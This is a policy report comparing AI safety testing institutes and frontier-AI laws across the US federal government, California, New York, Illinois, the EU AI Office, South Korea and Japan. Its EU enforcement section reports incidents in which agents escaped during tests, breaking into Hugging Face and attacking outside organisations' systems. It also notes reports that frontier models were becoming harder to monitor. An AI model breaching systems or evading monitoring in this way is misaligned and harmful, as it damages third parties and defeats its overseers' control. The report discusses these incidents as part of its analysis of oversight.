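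The uncertainty harms even companies that have done nothing wrong. A hospital that uses an American model to find flaws in its software could lose access to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did. The senators warned that buyers might turn to Chinese models instead, and pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, although other news may have contributed.

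Companies may also suspect that politics affects how officials treat them. Within four months, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, reportedly removed a CAISI director because he had worked at Anthropic, and forced two of the company's models offline. The jailbreak could still have been dangerous, and the quick settlement suggests that officials were not simply trying to ruin the company. But officials did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge the danger or their motives.

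If CAISI had tested the jailbreak and published a summary, other experts could have judged whether the flaw justified shutting down both models. The published accounts do not credit CAISI with finding the flaw or recommending the ban. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with CAISI's testers and still not know what would get its model restricted.

Cairncross is also set to combine influence over releases with supervision of testing. His office asked companies to keep models from the British. He is one of the officials the NSA must consult about covered models, reportedly helped tell CAISI to stop publishing, and is due to supervise three of its senior staff. This may make the government faster and better coordinated in an emergency, but CAISI's staff would have to report an embarrassing finding to an official who helped make the decisions it called into question.

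## American state laws and proposals for mandatory federal testing

CAISI's testers cannot make a company hand over a model. California, New York and Illinois can force a company to publish its safety plans, but none of them has a testing institute, so they can't check much of what developers tell them.

### Three state laws

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the table draws on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

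| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A report on each new model; larger developers also publish a safety framework | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
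| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for larger developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

CSIS gives a 15-day limit for Illinois, while Latham & Watkins gives 72 hours. The 72-hour figure is more likely to be right because Latham & Watkins wrote after the governor had signed the bill.

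The fines are small for companies of this size and far below what the European Union can impose. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million.

Audit requirements were the hardest provisions to pass. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, and California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025. CSIS reports that both states removed the requirement before their bills became law, in New York after fierce opposition. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included the power to shut down a model, which none of the three laws contains.

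Illinois kept the audit requirement. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on showing them at its offices and forbid note-taking.

But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The law's required contents for an audit report do not include a new test of any model. A company with a weak framework could still pass the audit by following it.

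None of the three laws requires a developer to submit a model to CAISI, and none gives CAISI's results any legal effect. A company could mention a CAISI test when it describes how outsiders assess its models. Illinois may accept compliance with federal standards in place of its own rules if its emergency management agency considers them substantially equivalent, but that clause does not cover test results.

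Suppose a developer tells Illinois that its new model gives no useful help with nerve agents, but CAISI's specialists have found in a classified test that it does. CAISI can warn the developer, but the Illinois law doesn't require it to tell the state, and secrecy rules might prevent it from doing so. The state's attorney general could sue over the false report but would probably never learn that it was false.

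### Who would do the testing?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to combine testing with legal force, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

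Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill on frontier AI, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees that day, and it had moved no further by September.

The FRONTIER Act would give the main checking job to private firms. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent verifiers. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI development spending, would each have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. The summary doesn't mention CAISI.

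Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the developer's precautions. That is a difficult judgment to entrust to a firm whose client is the developer. British MPs argued that elected politicians should decide what risk is acceptable. The bill does, however, ask Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

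A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead have the Energy Department run a programme of mandatory reviews for advanced AI systems. In June 2026, Hawley was still urging colleagues to pass it, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists with security clearances and some of the world's largest computers. It is also less involved than the Commerce Department in promoting American companies. But CAISI already works with developers and has experience testing their models, and a second federal tester would compete with it for staff.

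Senate majority leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

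The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks and give the government emergency powers. The members were still asking experts for advice on the bill's wording.

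*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. It proposes turning the American institute into an independent agency that would license developers before they train a large model. Commissioners from both parties would run the agency on staggered terms, so a new president could not replace them all at once. This would protect the institute from political change better than any bill in Congress, but it has the least support there.

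### When could the government stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

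The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials citing such a risk would have to put their reasons in writing and defend them. They could not use export controls instead, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026.

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in the state laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If so, the government could not block a model for helping someone make a nerve agent.

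Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but not need a licence. The government would have to prove to a court that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first, and the developer would have to challenge the order.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft also looks weaker than the company's public proposal of June 2026, which would have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said the two were consistent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised after the criticism to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

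The word "imminent" creates a problem for both texts. Tests usually show how a model could be misused, and rarely that somebody is about to misuse it. If testers found that an unreleased open-weight model could guide a novice through most of a biological attack, the developer could argue that no attack was imminent. Once the developer had published the weights, no order could recall them.

### A compulsory test with a deadline

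OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in June 2026. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would require the most capable models to undergo testing there before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines the plan clause by clause and concludes that its force depends on CAISI's capacity.

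Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 24 covered models a year and the law gives CAISI six weeks to test each one from the day it receives the model. Testing one model takes a team of ten people six weeks, so a team working 48 weeks a year can complete eight tests.

| Teams | Models tested if three arrive every six weeks | Models tested if six arrive together every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
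| 1 | 8 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| 2 | 16 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| 3 | 24 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 6 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

If six models arrive together, three teams can finish only one each before the deadline, and the other three models go on sale untested, even though three teams look sufficient on average. Such bunching is realistic because companies watch each other's launches. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026.

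CAISI would need six teams, or 60 people, to handle the busy periods. At $250,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times its present budget. Khan estimated that the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year, which would easily cover this. Recruiting would be harder, because AI companies pay experts more. If CAISI could fill only half the posts, half the models would again go untested whenever launches came close together.

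A developer that can launch as soon as the deadline passes also has little reason to lobby for more testers, and some reason to submit its model in a busy week. Khan suggested a limited extension instead. With three teams and an extra six weeks, CAISI could test all 24 models, although half of them would launch six weeks late. The delay would give developers a good reason to want CAISI properly staffed.

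Some deadline is still necessary, because without one an understaffed agency could delay a useful model indefinitely.

Even a completed test would not stop a developer from releasing a model. Khan described the scheme as a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The developer would still risk bad publicity and lawsuits, which may be enough to prevent most harms, but a lawsuit after a biological attack would come too late. The plan would improve on CAISI's present agreements, because testers would have guaranteed access to the models and the public would learn what they found.

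### Should federal law override the states?

OpenAI also wants Congress to adopt the states' common rules nationally and then override state laws on the same risks. The Trump administration wants to override these laws too, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups, according to *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, makes a similar case for one national standard.

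In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that the Constitution bars states from imposing burdens on the rest of the country that far outweigh the benefits at home. They thought many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, risked doing so.

The argument that regulation burdens start-ups is weak against these three laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the laws are so alike that they have created a national standard in practice. A company that can report a safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline.

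State laws on other uses of AI vary more. In 2025, 219 AI bills became law, about a fifth of those active. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited these figures to play down fears of a patchwork, but 219 new laws in a year could still create a lot of legal work for a company. The case for a single standard is therefore stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety.

Some members of both parties oppose a federal override of state AI laws. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, wants the SAFE AI Act to set a minimum that states can exceed, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be free to write its own safeguards. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025.

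Later proposals have been less demanding. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it unless it overrode state law more narrowly and strengthened federal powers.

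The FRONTIER Act would override state rules only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The Act would still override the main duties in all three state laws.

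Khan's strongest objection is that Congress can cancel a state law in a sentence, but a federal agency may need years to write definitions, develop tests and hire staff. In 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. If Congress cancelled SB 53 before its federal replacement was working, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. Illinois's law avoids that gap because the state accepts federal rules in place of its own only once equivalent ones exist.

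## The European AI Office: a testing body with legal powers

The European AI Office tests models alongside the safety institutes in the international network. Unlike the British and American institutes, it can also compel companies to fix breaches, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* points out. Its record is therefore the most direct evidence on whether legal powers make a testing body more credible. That record is still short, because the office's strongest powers took effect only on 2 August 2026.

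### Staff and outside experts

The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission lists six units in the Office, which cover AI safety, regulation and compliance, robotics and research, innovation policy, health, and socially useful AI. The Office therefore includes both officials who may one day have to withdraw a model and officials who want European companies to use more AI. In Britain, by contrast, ministers gave the job of promoting AI to different officials from those who test it.

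After Anthropic's Mythos models raised doubts about the EU's technical capacity, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

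Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's later figure suggests it fell short. The article also cited trouble filling two senior posts, the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed an adviser and had already recruited specialists from Google and Britain's institute, so the problem seems to be the number of staff more than their quality.

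The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials choose them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement, or take them from the Office's scientific panel. Officials must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best candidates, because private testers often work for the companies that build frontier models.

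Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel of independent experts, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the EU, and the Office can respond by testing the model.

### What developers have to do

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

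Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* puts the threshold at 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the stricter European duties but fall outside those state laws.

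Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model of this kind. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, they must then test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to break its safeguards, and assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Developers do this work themselves, and the Office checks it.

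These duties are broad, so the EU also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company may sign it or find another way to meet the same requirements. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and persuade officials that its own methods comply. Signing can reduce a company's fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

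### From a question to a fine

Suppose a developer called Halden had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year. It sells a frontier model in Europe and has told the AI Office that the model is of little use to hackers, but officials there doubt this.

Officials would normally begin with Article 91, which lets them demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, since officials cannot judge whether a company is complying without reliable information about its models. Halden can be fined for ignoring the request or for answering incompletely or misleadingly.

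The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The article also allows tests to investigate a systemic risk, without the Office having to show that the answers were inadequate.

Under the implementing regulation, the access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and anything Halden's own employees can use. Halden must remove restrictions that would seriously hinder the tests. Officials can also make Halden turn off its logging so that it cannot see which questions they ask. Britain's testers have to negotiate for this kind of access.

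Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require Halden to reduce the risk if the tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recall works if the model runs only on Halden's servers, but not if people have already downloaded its weights. If, during talks with the Office, Halden offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter.

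The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. The Commission would therefore find it harder to quickly stop a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Halden, with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

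| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

Because the maximum fine is never below €15 million, a small developer could lose a larger share of its turnover than a large one. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of that, although any fine has to be proportionate.

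The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act, refusing information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. It has to send Halden its preliminary findings first and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Halden can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, but each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years.

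### August 2025 and August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. The Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained how they assessed risks and officials suggested improvements. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access, require changes and impose fines. The Commission still describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice".

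Three weeks earlier, EU legislators had adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. It also changed how supervision is divided between the Office and national regulators. The Office can supervise some products that a company builds on its own model, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions for courts, police, border control and finance.

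The amending law did not change the main powers over models, which are in Articles 92, 93 and 101. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels every passage the law changed, and there are no labels in those articles.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found that the Office had been very cooperative before August but now expected companies to have their documents ready. It asked extra questions of companies whose models posed systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

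The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some dealt with the safety of the most advanced models and others with copyright and transparency. The copyright requests especially targeted companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A body that relied on voluntary cooperation could not make these companies answer.

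The Office's first difficult case was that summer's incidents with escaped agents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

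The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information instead. Virkkunen announced in Dublin in October that the Office had written to both companies about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that officials found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

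OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond requesting information in its most prominent case.

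### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies can plausibly argue that the Act does not cover the two incidents, because both happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not apply to models used for research or development before they go on the market. Lawyers therefore disputed the Act's reach as soon as the inquiries became public, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had reported similar doubts a month earlier, just after Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also got into three companies' systems.

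People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The argument is strongest where the model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. If an unreleased model did the damage, officials would have to show that the exemption does not protect a company whose research harms outsiders, and a court might disagree.

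The rules for reporting serious incidents are another weakness. The Act requires companies to report them "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days, and its general definition of a serious incident concentrates on results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and steals passwords might not meet that definition if nobody is hurt. A company could then argue that it doesn't have to report the break-in, although a cautious one would report it anyway.

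The code of practice partly addresses this objection. It requires signatories to make a first report of a serious cyberattack involving a model within five days. Even so, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Office may have known before Parliament did. If it didn't, the reporting duty had failed in the first case that attracted worldwide attention, after almost a year in force. At that time the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching this duty.

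### Access to American models

European testers waited months for Anthropic's most powerful models in 2026. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes five months of negotiations, which would have started around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In September the company gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received it three months earlier.

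| Model | Britain's institute | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Had early access and published its results | Talks with Anthropic began at about this time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Was running it by 25 July | ENISA had it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | Tested it in the week of release | ENISA was testing it by 11 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, released 1 September | Did not receive it | Anthropic offered it only to American organisations |

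Britain had access to Mythos 5 more than six weeks before news of ENISA's access came out. Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, nine days before that news. Britain and the EU got access to OpenAI's model within about a week of each other.

This is weak evidence that Britain's friendly approach works better than Europe's law. The Office had no enforcement powers for most of those five months, and the American export order in June interrupted access to Mythos 5 for everyone. ENISA is also a separate agency, and it got the model by agreement. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (New Indian Express, 2026) describes negotiations and does not mention a legal order.

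ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Office gained its powers. Anthropic may have preferred to grant access before anyone tried to use those powers, or it may equally have been ready to widen access anyway, as it did with other partners.

The law's main limit is that it depends on the European market. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the research exemption makes that doubtful for a model that nobody in Europe can buy, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

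The Office may be able to get round this, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Office could ask for the same access as Anthropic's employees, including the weights and the ability to change how the model runs. Testers could then see what the model does when its safeguards are off, whatever Anthropic calls that version.

### What compulsion has bought so far

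Legal powers have so far helped Europe get information about companies more than access to models. Over 30 providers received questions that they could not lawfully ignore, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to disclose more about their summer incidents than they had chosen to. British ministers had no similar power to make the companies answer.

Britain has been better than the EU at gathering its own evidence. Its institute ran frontier models through the same simulated attacks for months and published the scores. The Commission has announced no comparable test of a frontier model under Article 92, and much of what it receives from companies is confidential. A European hospital deciding how worried to be about Mythos would have learned more from the British institute than from the Commission.

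This imbalance worries some supporters of the Act. In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. For example, developers report how much computing power they used and how their models scored, and officials often cannot check this independently. The signatories wanted the EU to build the ability to check and to use all its powers, including testing models, fining companies and removing models from the market.

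Article 92 already gives the Office the legal power to test models, so it mainly needs more staff and experience. Forty specialists could probably test a few important models thoroughly each year, but they could not test every model that way while also reading replies from 30 companies.

Political pressure could also hold the Office back. The companies it is most likely to fine are American, and the US government has told its own testing institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A large fine might provoke retaliation. The United States can also cut off the supply of models, as it did in June. The Commission could do little more than ask for fair treatment, a request reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

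There is no clear evidence yet that this pressure has changed a decision. The Commission kept questioning two leading American companies through the autumn, and spending two months on questions before a formal investigation is not unusually cautious when the legal basis is in dispute. The Commission has also been looking for help abroad. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that it was raising AI incidents at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because such incidents often cross borders.

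The Office is better protected against a change of government than the British and American institutes, which their governments have renamed and reorganised without new laws. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to remove the Office's powers over frontier models. They amended it in July 2026, with the stated aim of simplifying it, and left those powers in place.

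## South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia: institutes with and without an AI law

South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia are easier to compare with one another than with Britain or the United States, because each is a rich democracy with a small safety institute in the international network and none is home to a leading frontier developer. South Korea and Japan have passed general AI laws, while Canada and Australia have not. If a law by itself makes an institute more credible, there should be evidence that the South Korean and Japanese institutes are more credible than the other two.

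| | South Korea | Japan | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | IPA, a government agency for information technology | The federal industry department | The federal industry department |
| Start | November 2024 | February 2024 | November 2024 | Announced November 2025, working from 2026 |
| Main work | Research on risks and on ways to test models | Guides to testing, and tests in Japanese | Testing methods and grants for outside research | Monitoring, testing and advice to other agencies |
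| AI law | In force since January 2026, with fines | Passed in May 2025, without penalties | None; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | None; ministers promised one in November 2026 |
| Known agreements with frontier developers | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic and Microsoft |

The Japanese and Korean institutes both opened before their legislatures passed the laws, so the laws cannot explain why they exist.

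Funding also complicates the comparison. The Australian institute has A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, put Canada's funding at around A$50 million over five years, Singapore's at A$11 million a year and Britain's at A$460 million in the 2025 spending review. Over four years, the British figure is about 15 times Australia's. South Korea and Japan have no comparable public figures, and staff numbers are incomplete for all four countries. The Korean institute planned to have about 30 people in its first full year.

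### South Korea: a law with its fines on hold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, described South Korea as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law.

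The act gives the safety institute a basis in statute. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of articles. It allows, but does not require, the science minister to run an institute to study AI risks, develop ways of testing for them and work with other countries.

Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and label its output. Those that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, must also manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. CSET's translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes the assessment of schoolchildren among these uses, so a company that sells software for marking school exams has these extra duties.

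The third set of duties concerns frontier models. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The act does not require them to give the institute a model. The institute's staff would be the obvious people to read those reports, but there is no public account that they have done so.

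If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send investigators and order the company to stop or correct the violation. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), while the EU's maximum fines for large developers run to hundreds of millions of euros. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the act requires one, or disobeying an order. A frontier developer that skipped its risk assessment could therefore be fined only if it then ignored an order to do one.

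The government announced that it would not impose even these fines during a guidance period of at least a year, and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The duties themselves have applied since January 2026, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law, but during the guidance period the government will probably advise it rather than investigate it.

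The guidance period is due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, according to the Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper. The federation argued that the government should not fine companies before settling the detailed standards. The extension was one of 169 regulatory changes the federation requested. Small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready.

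This complaint has some merit. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a 2025 report from the American think tank ITIF, criticised the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Six months after the act took effect, the business newspaper Edaily reported that companies were still concerned about how officials would decide what counts as high-impact AI. But the threshold for frontier models is numerical, and the companies that train such models are not small. The government could extend the grace period for exam-marking software and let it expire for frontier developers.

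Amazon's cloud business said Korea's approach could be a reference for other countries because it put guidance before punishment in the first year, according to 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, a report by the Korean news agency Newspim. A large supplier of AI services was unlikely to object to a year without fines.

The act is also partly an industrial policy, with a chapter on developing AI technology and the industry. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, Edaily reported, and provide help for people who struggle to use AI. The science ministry therefore promotes the companies it is supposed to supervise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points to the further difficulty of fitting the ministry's rules together with those of the data protection authority.

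### Japan: a law that asks

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025, 15 months after the safety institute opened. The act set up a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a national plan. The act gives the government no power to impose fines or take a model off the market.

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives officials a legal basis for asking questions. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalty for refusing.

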